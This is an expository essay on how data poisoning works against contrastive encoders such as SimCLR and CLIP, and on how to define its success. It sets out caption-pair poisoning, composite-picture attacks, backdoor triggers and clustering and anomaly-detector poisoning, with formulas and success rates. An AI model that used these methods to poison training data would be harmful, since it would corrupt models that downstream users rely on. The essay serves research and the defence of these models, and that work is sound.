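# What counts as a successful poisoning attack on a contrastive learner

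## Contrastive pretraining, and what poisoning means for an ordinary classifier

Data poisoning attacks a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples, and the harm appears later, when people use the model. The first known attack, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates to 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language systems.

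Most of this research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Contrastive learning instead trains an encoder, a function that turns an input such as a photograph into a vector, called its embedding. The training data are pairs of items that belong together, without class labels. Other people then build on the encoder, for purposes that whoever trained it may not know about. Anyone who knows the attacker's aim can check whether a poisoning attack on a classifier worked, but it is much less clear what to check for an encoder.

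### Poisoning a classifier

A classifier learns from a training set $X$ of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is the label someone has given it. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, describe a poisoning attack as follows. The attacker picks an input $x'$ and a wrong class $y'$, then inserts a set $P$ of poisoned examples into the training data. The unsuspecting victim runs the usual training algorithm on $X \cup P$ and obtains a model $h$. The attack succeeds if $h(x') = y'$.

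Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of road signs, and an attacker wants it to classify one particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The crudest method is to add a few copies of that photograph to the training data with the label "speed limit". This is called label flipping, and NIST counts it as an effective targeted attack wherever the attacker controls the labels. A classifier usually learns by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. If the model gives the poisoned photograph a 1% probability of being a speed limit sign, the loss on that example is about 4.6. At 99%, it is about 0.01. Training therefore raises the probability of "speed limit" for that photograph, which moves the model towards the attacker's goal, $h(x') = y'$. The attacker can put this goal directly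 into the data because the training labels are the same classes that the model predicts.

The attack may fail, because the correctly labeled stop signs in $X$ push the model toward the correct class. But we can settle whether it worked by giving the trained model the photograph and checking which class it predicts.

Attackers often cannot change the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone may submit a file, but antivirus software labels it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the inputs slightly and leaves every label correct. One such technique is feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a particular stop sign, the target, to be classified as a speed limit sign. The attacker takes an image of a speed limit sign and perturbs it, invisibly to a person, until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the target. The perturbed image's correct label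 is also the one the attacker wants the target to receive, and a classifier that learns this label for the image tends to apply it to the target too. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that this technique depends on the internal representation staying fixed while the classifier learns, and may fail when the victim trains the whole model from scratch.

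Researchers sort poisoning attacks mainly by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses one input, or a small set, and leaves the model's behaviour on everything else unchanged. For example, the model might classify one chosen stop sign as a speed limit sign but still recognise other stop signs. The set may be larger than this definition implies. *How Do We Attack a Contrastive Model?* (Paynter, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who labels pictures of a certain black cat "dog" so that the model misclassifies black cats in future, which extends the target from one animal to a whole kind of animal. Attacks on such subpopulations exist, and they need a criterion for which inputs belong.

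A backdoor attack causes errors on any input that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, rather than on particular inputs. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and labels them "speed limit", so the classifier learns to connect the two. It then misclassifies any stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign, but does not make this error on clean stop signs. BadNets (2017), the first attack of this type, used a small patch in the image as the trigger.

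Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, aims to make the model perform badly in general. In the survey's road-sign illustration, the poisoned examples rotate the boundary between the two classes, so that ordinary stop signs land on the wrong side. NIST observes that a victim who monitors accuracy will usually notice this kind of attack. A good targeted or backdoor attack leaves accuracy unchanged.

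Cinà and colleagues put all of this into one mathematical form, an optimisation inside an optimisation. Slightly simplified, a targeted attacker looks for the poison $P$ that solves

$$\min_{P}\; L(V;\theta^{*}) + L(V_t;\theta^{*}), \qquad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(X \cup P;\,\theta).$$

The right-hand part describes the victim's training, where $\theta^{*}$ is the set of model parameters that minimises the loss on the poisoned data. The left-hand part is the attacker's objective. $V$ is a set of clean validation examples with their true labels, and a low loss on it means that the model still works. $V_t$ contains the attacker's targets, labelled with the classes the attacker wants instead of the correct ones. For a backdoor, the images in $V_t$ carry the trigger. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker drops $V_t$ and maximises the loss on $V$.

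Every version of the goal contains $L$, which compares the model's answer with a label, so without labels the goal is undefined until something replaces them. Poisoning without labels is older than contrastive learning. NIST lists attacks on anomaly detectors and on programs that cluster malware by its behaviour. But those systems still output an alarm or a cluster, so one can count the mistakes.

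### Training on pairs

Labels are expensive. Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Instead of labels, contrastive learning uses the knowledge that two items belong together, which is cheaper to obtain.

The simplest version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced for images alone in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two copies of one image form a positive pair, and the $2(N-1)$ copies of all the other images serve as negatives for each of them. A batch of 8,192 images therefore gives every positive pair 16,382 negatives. The encoder $f$ turns each copy into a vector, and a small second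 network (the projection head) maps that vector into the space where the loss applies. Training adjusts both networks to make the mapped vectors of a positive pair similar to each other and different from those of their negatives. Afterwards the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. SimCLR doesn't check what the images show when it chooses negatives, so if a batch contains photographs of two different stop signs, training pushes their vectors apart.

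The usual loss for this purpose is InfoNCE, a name that goes back to van den Oord and colleagues' *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). SimCLR uses a close variant. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\big(s(u,v_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}\exp\big(s(u,v_i)/\tau\big)}\right].$$

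Here $u = f(x)$ is the embedding of an input $x$, $v_0$ is the embedding of its positive partner, and $v_1, \ldots, v_K$ are the embeddings of $K$ negatives drawn at random from the data. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and $-1$ for opposite vectors. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these draws.

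Suppose, for example, that the partner has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarity 0.1 each. At $\tau = 0.5$, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 0.71 and the loss is about 0.34, which training can still reduce. At $\tau = 0.1$, the same similarities give a fraction of about 0.999 and a loss near zero.

That fraction is a probability, and the whole expression is the same cross-entropy loss used to train the road sign classifier. Here, though, the encoder is trained to identify the partner of $x$ among $K+1$ candidates, rather than what the picture shows. The label is only the partner's position in the list of candidates, and the training procedure assigns a new one in every batch.

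*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) describes well-trained embeddings by two properties, alignment and uniformity. Wang and Isola scale every embedding to length one, so that all of them lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. Alignment means that partners lie close together. Its measure is $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^{+})\|^{\alpha}$, the expected distance between partners raised to a power $\alpha > 0$. Uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. Its measure is $\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{2}}$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent inputs and $t > 0$. Both measures are losses, so lower values mean closer partners and a more even spread.

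Their main theorem ties the two properties to the training loss. As the number of negatives $K$ grows without limit, the contrastive loss minus $\log K$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\, e^{f(x^{-})^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big],$$

where $x^{+}$ is the partner of $x$ and $x^{-}$ a random other input. The first term is at its lowest exactly when every pair coincides, the second when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, provided that an encoder with that property exists. Without the second term an encoder could satisfy the first by sending every input to one and the same point, the failure that *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) and others call collapse. The theorem is about a limit, and on a finite dataset no encoder can have both properties perfectly: if all copies of an image share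 one point, finitely many images fill finitely many points. It also covers only losses of this form. BYOL, which researchers usually count among the contrastive methods, has no explicit negatives and avoids collapse through an asymmetry between two networks, as Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, note.

Two consequences matter for defining an attack. The first is that an attacker cannot simply pick a point in the embedding space and aim for it, because no region has a meaning assigned in advance. InfoNCE depends on the embeddings only through their similarities to one another, so rotating the entire sphere would not change the loss. In a classifier, by contrast, someone decides before training that output 7 means "speed limit".

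The other concerns quality. Neither alignment nor uniformity takes class into account, so an encoder could do well on both and still scatter stop signs across the sphere, as long as the two copies of each photograph stay together. Wang and Isola found that their measures agree strongly with performance on later tasks, so in practice the geometry is a guide to usefulness, but this depends on how the trainer makes the pairs. Chen and colleagues found in 2020 that with only one type of alteration, the network could match pairs almost perfectly and yet learn poor embeddings. They suspected that because crops of the same photograph share a colour distribution, the network can match colours without learning anything about objects. Raising the colour distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength made the pairing harder and increased later classification accuracy from 59.6% to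 63.2%. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that an encoder is good or that it is unpoisoned.

In the methods above, both items in a pair come from a single image. Multimodal contrastive learning pairs items of different kinds, most often an image and its caption. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) and trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, $f$ for images and $g$ for text, which map into the same space. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N \times N$ combinations of an image with a caption. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. The loss measures how well the model picks out the caption for each image and the image for each caption. At CLIP's batch size of 32,768,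 each batch has more than a billion mismatched combinations.

Unlike a class label, a caption is free text and doesn't come from a fixed list, but an attacker can use it, like a crop, for part of what a label would do. Radford and colleagues remark that earlier researchers had variously described much the same kind of caption-based training as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

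### Using the finished encoder

An encoder on its own classifies nothing. Somebody has to add a readout, a procedure that turns embeddings into answers.

The most common method in research is the linear probe. The user collects labelled examples for a task, such as recognising road signs, runs them through the encoder without changing it, and trains a linear classifier $z$ on the resulting vectors. The complete classifier is $h(x) = z(f(x))$. In 2020, SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, matching a standard network trained with labels throughout. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still uses the probe as a standard protocol. A linear classifier can be enough because, in Wang and Isola's picture, the vectors lie on a sphere, where a single flat plane can separate a tightly clustered class from the rest. Users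 may also fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on their labelled data.

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, write the sequence as two separate minimisations. The first finds the encoder with the lowest contrastive loss on the poisoned, unlabelled data. The second keeps that encoder fixed and finds the linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy loss on a new labelled dataset. Only the second step uses labels, and someone other than the attacker supplies them. Carlini and Terzis explicitly require the same separation in their experiments with probes, where the attacker sees neither the downstream data nor the training algorithm once the encoder is released.

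Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples, but it needs a text encoder, so it is available for CLIP and not for SimCLR. The user writes a description $t_i$ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each description into a vector $g(t_i)$, and an image $x$ gets the class whose vector is most similar to $f(x)$. In 2021 CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a supervised network, on ImageNet in this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Researchers often run both readouts on the same encoder. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) reports zero-shot accuracy with CLIP's own descriptions alongside the accuracy of a probe fitted by logistic regression.

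In either case the user supplies the classes. One user may sort street photographs by type of sign, while another sorts the same photographs into day and night using the same embeddings. If a poisoner has moved the embedding of one stop sign close to those of speed limit signs, the first user gets a wrong answer, but the second may well notice nothing.

The definition of a successful attack on a classifier fails here for two reasons. The training data has no class labels, so the attacker can't falsify one as with the stop sign. The output $f(x')$ is also a vector, which can be wrong only relative to a task and, since readouts can disagree, a particular way of reading it. Writing about Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP, Paynter notes that "it's not immediately obvious what an attack means". The aim might be to spoil the representation, to cause a mistake in later classification, or something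 else. Paynter's provisional answer is that the attacker forces certain inputs into the "wrong area" of the embedding space and hopes that the error carries through to the downstream task. This answer still requires someone to specify which area is wrong.

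## What replaces the flipped label

Contrastive training data have no labels, so an attacker cannot use label flipping. *How Do We Attack a Contrastive Model?* draws the same conclusion for backdoors, because an attacker who adds a trigger to some images has no label to attach to them.

That argument rules out only label flipping. It would rule out every way of steering a contrastive learner only if class labels alone determined which inputs a model treats alike. In contrastive learning, the positive pairs determine this, and anyone who can add training data can influence the pairs.

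A false pair can train a model toward the attacker's goal, as a flipped label does, but it doesn't also specify which output will count as success.

### Two ways to make a false pair

With captioned images, the attacker can write the pair directly. Carlini and Terzis take a photograph $x'$ and a class $y'$, collect a set $C$ of captions that suit $y'$, and add every combination of the photograph with one of them:

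$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}.$$

For the stop sign from the earlier example, one such caption might read "a speed limit sign on a country road". Training raises the similarity between the image embedding $f(x')$ and the text embedding $g(c)$. The clean data contain real photographs of speed limit signs with similar captions, so $g(c)$ already lies near the embeddings of those photographs. If $f(x')$ moves towards $g(c)$, it also moves towards those image embeddings.

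When the training data contains only images, the attacker cannot supply a pair directly, because the training procedure makes the pairs by cropping. The attacker in *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) instead supplies a single picture with two subjects, for example a stop sign on the left and a speed limit sign on the right. When one crop in a positive pair shows the stop sign and the other shows the speed limit sign, training pulls the embeddings of the two signs together.

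Many pairs of crops do not have this effect. If each crop falls entirely within one half of the picture, the two crops show different signs only about half the time. A large crop shows parts of both signs. But training goes through the data many times (300 in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues) and takes new crops each time, so every composite picture has many chances to produce the pair the attacker wants.

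To test whether the attack depends on cropping, Liu and colleagues pretrained encoders with and without it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, then fitted a classifier for a different ten-class task. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials with cropping and 10% without it. Removing cropping also lowered the classifier's accuracy on other images from 71.5% to 39.1%. If a ten-class classifier with 39.1% accuracy spreads its errors evenly, it will pick any particular wrong class about 7% of the time, so one success in ten trials is roughly what we'd expect with no attack. The results are consistent with the attack depending on cropping, but they don't isolate cropping as the cause, because the encoder also became much worse in general.

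An attacker who poisons captions has to lie, but one who uses composite pictures does not. If a caption calls a stop sign a speed limit sign, a person who checks the pair can see that it is false. Liu and colleagues point out that composite pictures also occur naturally on the internet. Their attack works because training treats two crops of one picture as belonging together, and the attacker has chosen a picture for which this gives a bad result.

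### Moving the image or moving the text

A false caption gives the attacker less control than a false label. A classifier's labels are fixed outputs, so the model can fit a mislabelled photograph only by changing how it classifies that photograph. With a caption, training can also change the caption's embedding. Carlini and Terzis list three ways to fit the pair $(x', c)$: the image embedding can move towards the text, the text embedding towards the image, or both. (They write that the model must "minimize" the inner product $\langle f(x'), g(c)\rangle$, but this is a slip, since training raises it for a positive pair.) If the two vectors start at right angles, turning either one by 90 degrees, or each by 45 degrees, brings them together, and the loss on the pair itself doesn't favour any of these.

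Carlini and Terzis want the poisoning to move the image embedding. If the caption's embedding moves instead, the photograph's embedding stays near those of other stop signs, and a linear probe, which uses only the image encoder, will still classify it correctly. They therefore pair the photograph with many different captions. The model could fit all these pairs by changing the embedding of every caption, but changing the embedding of one photograph is simpler. When the captions come from the training set, as some of theirs do, each one also appears with its original image, and training on that pair probably limits how far the caption's embedding moves.

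In a footnote, they add that the problem disappears if the attacker doesn't mind whether the image or the text ends up in the wrong place. The ambiguity is therefore a problem only for an attacker who has chosen one of these goals in advance.

Their results are indirect evidence that the image's embedding moves. In their experiments with single target images, linear probes were vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classifiers were. A change in either encoder could fool a zero-shot classifier, but only a change in the image encoder could fool a probe.

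In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of poisoning on the two encoders. They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP on captioned photographs. To one dataset they added 125 false pairs, 0.08% of the data, which joined captions about sheep to pictures of aeroplanes. To another they added 1,420 pairs, about 0.24%, which joined captions about boats to pictures of dogs. They then used the model to search for images with new captions about sheep or boats, and checked where the aeroplanes or dogs appeared in the results. In some runs they froze one encoder so that only the other could learn from the poison.

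The table gives two of their measures. "First place" is the share of searches whose top result shows the attacker's class, so a higher number means a stronger attack. "Best rank" is the average position of the highest-placed image of that class, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Encoders free to change | Sheep to aeroplane: first place | Sheep to aeroplane: best rank | Boat to dog: first place | Boat to dog: best rank |
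|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.0% | 2.2 | 1.2% | 15.3 |
| Image only | 20.0% | 3.0 | 0.8% | 17.6 |
| Text only | 25.6% | 3.5 | 3.2% | 23.2 |
| Neither | 0.0% | 47.9 | 0.4% | 126.7 |

The attack works through either encoder. Which one is more vulnerable depends on the measure, since attacking the image encoder alone gives the better average rank, while attacking the text encoder alone puts the attacker's class in first place more often. The difference hardly matters for the attacker in Carlini and Terzis's footnote, because a search returns an aeroplane for "sheep" whenever the text and the image have come close together, whichever of them moved.

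Yang and colleagues also compared the embeddings from a poisoned model with those from a model fine-tuned on clean data, and found that the image embeddings differed more than the text embeddings. The comparison makes sense because both models started from the same pretrained CLIP. The embeddings of two encoders trained from scratch might differ by an arbitrary rotation of the space, so the distance between their embeddings of the same photograph would be a poor measure of poisoning's effect. Carlini and Terzis do train from scratch, so the finding may not carry over to their attack.

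Composite pictures raise a similar ambiguity within a single encoder. Pulling a stop sign and a speed limit sign together could move the stop sign toward the speed limit signs, as the attacker intends, or move that one speed limit sign toward the stop signs. Liu and colleagues combine the target with many different pictures of the target class, 50 in their standard setting. This variety plausibly helps in the same way as the varied captions, because moving one target is easier than moving 50 other images. Success did rise with the number of these pictures before levelling off, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance that the target ends up close to at least some of them.

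### Whether a caption is a label

Researchers disagree about whether caption poisoning is a new kind of attack or only label flipping in another form. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat it as a form of label flipping in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*. They test whether a dataset's owner could use six attacks on image-only contrastive learners as watermarks, hidden marks that later reveal whether someone trained on the data. They leave out attacks involving captions, arguing that changing a caption changes the supervision the model receives, which makes it "analogous to label manipulation" and easier than poisoning images alone.

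*How Do We Attack a Contrastive Model?* asks whether the caption plays the role of a label and answers "Not really", because nobody reduces the caption to a single class and the model uses all of its text. Radford and colleagues likewise contrast captions with the standard "gold label", for which annotators vote on one of $N$ classes.

The strongest support for Dai and colleagues comes from zero-shot classification, where the possible answers are pieces of text. CLIP uses 80 templates for its class descriptions, such as "a photo of a basketball" or "a toy basketball", and in one version of their attack Carlini and Terzis use the same 80 templates as captions. Training on the false pair then raises the same similarity that the zero-shot classifier later computes, which comes close to label flipping. Carlini and Terzis sometimes succeeded with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, while Liu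 and colleagues added 500 composite pictures to 50,000 images in their standard CIFAR-10 setting. These numbers are consistent with the claim that captions make poisoning easier, although the models, datasets and tasks were different.

A false caption is less like a flipped label when a linear probe is used, because the caption then matters only if it has moved the image embedding. A caption may also describe something other than the class it mentions. When Carlini and Terzis searched for captions containing "basketball", they found some about the game and one about a "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home". They report that the attack still works because most of the captions fit the class.

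Dai and colleagues are right that captions let an attacker write part of the supervision by hand, which an image-only dataset does not allow. But calling captions labels overstates what the attacker controls, especially when the attacker doesn't know the readout. Unlike a false label, a false caption doesn't fix the answer that the model has to learn. It leaves open which embedding will change and which of the user's classes, if any, the caption corresponds to.

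### Classes in the attacker's plan

In all of these attacks, the attacker knows the classes. Carlini and Terzis start with a class name and search for captions that contain it. The attacker in *PoisonedEncoder* chooses a downstream task and a target class, then collects reference inputs, which are pictures from that class. Other attackers choose pictures from one category to carry a backdoor trigger, or add the same small disturbance to every picture of one class. A dataset is called unlabelled because the training procedure receives no labels, but the attacker may still have labels for the few items that matter.

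A keyword search can supply this information well enough for an attack to work. Yang and colleagues ran their sheep-to-aeroplane attack on Visual Genome, a collection of images with short descriptions and no class labels. They counted an image as showing sheep if its text contained "sheep", "lamb" or "goat", and as showing an aeroplane if the text contained "plane" or "jet". They poisoned the model on this dataset and then ran searches on another. An aeroplane appeared among the first five results in 88% of the searches for sheep, compared with 86.4% when they had poisoned the model on data like those they searched.

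However, the attacker's classes may not match the contents of the training images. Yang and colleagues tried the attack on every combination of 20 classes and found that it was usually much weaker when the target class was "person". Many training images with other labels also contained people, including one labeled "chair" that showed several people sitting together. They suggest that these extra pictures of people, with their truthful captions, counteract the false pairs.

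### Unlabelled data and a fixed output

If missing labels alone made success undefined, we would expect it to be undefined in every kind of learning that uses unlabelled data. We can check this against earlier work on poisoning.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied a case that lies between ordinary classification and contrastive learning. In semi-supervised learning, the trainer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and uses both to build an ordinary classifier. During training, the model guesses labels for the unlabelled examples and then learns from its own guesses. Carlini's attacker can add only unlabelled images, and wants the classifier to assign an image $x^*$ to a wrong class $y^*$. The attacker takes a labelled image $x'$ that really belongs to $y^*$ and adds a series of blends,

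$$(1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is $x'$ itself, and the model soon learns to classify it correctly as $y^*$. It then gives the same label to the next, nearly identical blend and trains on that prediction. The label spreads along the series in this way until it reaches $x^*$. Carlini found that the attack could succeed when the blends made up only 0.1% of the unlabelled data. The attacker never writes a label, but success is still defined as in label flipping, $h(x^*) = y^*$, because the finished model $h$ is still a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

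Anomaly detection can do without labels altogether. The detector that Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed keeps the average $c$ of recent data, such as requests to a web server. It accepts an input $x$ if $\|x - c\| \le r$ and raises an alarm otherwise. The attacker has a malicious request $A$ that lies outside this ball and wants the detector to accept it. To achieve this, the attacker sends requests that fall just inside the ball on the side facing $A$. The detector accepts them and includes them in its average, so the ball drifts towards $A$. Kloft and Laskov, who published a journal version in 2012, measure progress by the relative displacement

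$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r},$$

where $c_0$ is the original centre, $c_i$ is the centre after $i$ steps, and $a$ is the vector of length one that points from $c_0$ towards $A$.

Suppose $A$ lies three radii from the original centre. The detector will accept it once the centre has moved two radii, when $D_i = 2$. If each new request counts for one hundredth of the average, one attack request can move the centre by at most $r/100$. The attacker therefore needs 200 of them, provided no ordinary requests arrive to pull the centre back.

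The displacement is a geometric measure, like the distance between two embeddings. But it has a clear meaning here because the detector has a threshold, and the attack succeeds once $A$ falls on the accepted side. Kloft and Laskov also measure it in a space that stays the same throughout the attack. An encoder has no threshold of its own, and poisoned training changes its embedding space.

Clustering is a harder case, because the groups that a clustering algorithm finds have no names. In supervised learning, one kind of attack is defined as hiding malicious samples from detection without changing how legitimate samples are classified. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, observe that this definition doesn't generally apply to clustering, where no class counts as malicious or legitimate. They therefore define success by comparing how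 the algorithm groups the original points before and after the attacker's points are added.

To measure the change, they write a clustering as a matrix $Y$ with one row for each data point and one column for each cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of $YY^{\top}$ for two points is then 1 if they share a cluster and 0 if they do not. The distance between the clusterings before and after the attack is

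$$d(Y, Y') = \|YY^{\top} - Y'Y'^{\top}\|_F,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that we square all the entries of the difference, add them up and take the square root. Suppose that four points form the clusters $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, and the attacker adds a few points in the gap that cause the algorithm to merge them. Four pairs of points that used to be separate now share a cluster. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the distance is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. In an experiment with handwritten digits, points that the attacker placed in such gaps made up 1% of the data and broke one original cluster into about 34 pieces.

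This definition needs neither labels nor a correct answer. But it measures change rather than harm, so an attack that happened to improve a bad clustering would also count as a success. Biggio and colleagues also define a targeted version, in which the attacker specifies a desired clustering. The original points keep their groups, and some chosen samples, perhaps malware, join a group of the attacker's choice. The closer the actual result comes to this clustering, the better the attack works.

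Even so, they had to choose a specific output before they could measure anything. Their algorithm, single-linkage hierarchical clustering, produces a tree that records the order in which groups merge, and cutting the tree at different heights gives different clusters. They assumed a cut that brings the result as close as possible to the clustering without the attack, so that their figures show the least damage the attack could do. They concede that this may be unrealistic, since the algorithm doesn't know what the clustering would have been without the attack. The cut serves the same function as an encoder's readout, and the attack's success depends on it.

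In principle, their comparison could extend to embeddings. We could compute the similarities $f(x_i)^{\top}f(x_j)$ for all pairs in a set of clean inputs and check how much poisoning changes them. Rotating the whole space would not change these similarities, just as renaming the clusters does not change $YY^{\top}$. But contrastive training uses random crops and batches, so two clean runs would also differ somewhat, and we would need to know how much change is normal. Even a large change might make no difference to a particular user's task.

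Liu and colleagues explain that one defence for classifiers, removing training examples that raise the error rate, doesn't transfer to contrastive learning, partly because it is hard to say what the "error rate" of an encoder on a pretraining input would be. Adding labels to the training data would not solve this. Suppose a trainer uses class labels to choose the positive pairs, so that any two photographs of stop signs form a pair, and then releases only the encoder. An attacker could flip labels to pair a stop sign with many speed limit signs. The encoder would still output only vectors, so it would be just as hard to say what counts as an error.

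## Targeted poisoning: moving the embedding of one input

An attacker who targets a single input wants $h(x') = y'$, as with an ordinary classifier. But here $h$ consists of the encoder and a readout that somebody else will train later. Liu and colleagues therefore define the goal for the encoder alone, which is to give the target input an embedding similar to those of the reference inputs from the target class. In the road sign example, the embedding of one stop sign should end up among those of speed limit signs.

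Their reason is that the attacker has no control over how the downstream classifier learns, so it is hard to express the goal in terms of that classifier's answers. The attacker can influence the embeddings more directly. If the target's embedding is close to those of many speed limit signs, a classifier that learns to label those signs correctly will probably give the target the same label. Feature collision relies on a similar inference within a fixed representation, whereas here the attacker changes the representation itself.

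### The similarity objective

Liu and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation with two levels. In condensed notation, the attacker looks for the poisoning images $X_p$ that solve

$$\max_{X_p}\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x',\,x_r)\,\in\, M} s\big(f_{\theta^*}(x'),\, f_{\theta^*}(x_r)\big), \qquad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(X_c \cup X_p;\,\theta).$$

The set $M$ contains every pair of a target input $x'$ and a reference input $x_r$ from the class the attacker wants for that target, and $|M|$ is its size. The attacker may have several targets, possibly from different downstream tasks. The left-hand part, the outer level, is the average cosine similarity $s$ over the pairs. With one target and 50 reference inputs, this is the average of 50 similarities.

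The right-hand part, the inner level, is the victim's own training. The victim minimises the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$ on the clean images $X_c$ and the poison $X_p$ together, and obtains the encoder $f_{\theta^*}$. The attacker can't solve the problem directly, because they would have to work out how each change to $X_p$ alters the result of training on unknown data with an unknown loss. They use the composite pictures instead. When training pulls together a crop of the target and a crop of a reference input, it also raises the outer average.

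At the outer level, if we scale all embeddings to length one, the average similarity between a single target and the references equals $f(x') \cdot \bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the reference embeddings. For given references, it is highest when the target points in the same direction as $\bar{r}$, where it equals the length of $\bar{r}$. This length is below 1 unless all the references coincide. For example, two references at right angles to each other have a mean of length 0.71, so no target can have an average similarity above 0.71 with them. A similarity of 0.7 may therefore be close to the maximum for a scattered class but well below it for a compact one.

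The objective also depends only on the target and its references. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would reach the maximum of 1, but a classifier built on it would put all images in one class, making the attack obvious. Unlike the targeted objective for classifiers, this one has no term for performance on clean data. It relies on the inner level to prevent identical embeddings, since contrastive training normally keeps embeddings apart. Liu and colleagues check separately that the encoder remains useful by comparing the accuracy of downstream classifiers built on clean and poisoned encoders.

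### What ten trials can establish

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues (2022) pretrained a small network, ResNet18, with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, adding composite pictures equal to 1% of the data. They then froze the encoder and fitted a one-layer classifier for one of three tasks: STL10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles), Facemask (whether a person is wearing a mask) or EuroSAT (ten classes of satellite image). For each trial, they picked a random test image as the target and a random wrong class for it. The attacker's 50 reference inputs came from the test set of the same downstream dataset. This favours the attacker, since pictures collected from the internet might resemble the user's data less closely.

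They compared their attack with two others they had adapted to contrastive learning. One blends the target with reference inputs, as in Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning. The other, Witches' Brew, chooses poison so that training on it changes the model in the direction the attacker wants. The table gives the success rate for each task and, for STL10, the mean similarity between the target and its references.

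| Attack | Mean similarity (STL10) | Success on STL10 | Success on Facemask | Success on EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | not given | not given | not given |
| Witches' Brew | 0.257 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Blends | 0.463 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Composite pictures | 0.689 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The attacks rank in the same order in every column. Those that bring the target closer to the references also fool the classifier more often, which supports the choice of objective. The poison did little damage elsewhere. Accuracy on STL10 was 71.8% with a clean encoder and 71.5% with a poisoned one.

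Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so a single trial changes it by 0.1. The 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97% for eight successes in ten and about 19% to 81% for five in ten, so we can't conclude that STL10 is easier to attack than EuroSAT. The comparison between attacks is better supported because Liu and colleagues repeated it with encoders pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, where composite pictures had success rates of 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4 on the three tasks. Across all six settings, composite pictures succeeded in 43 of 60 trials, blends in 27 and Witches' Brew in 3.

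There are only ten trials because each one needs a newly trained encoder. Pretraining ten encoders on the full ImageNet collection took about five days, and Liu and colleagues could run only one such experiment. The attack succeeded in seven of the ten trials on the Facemask task.

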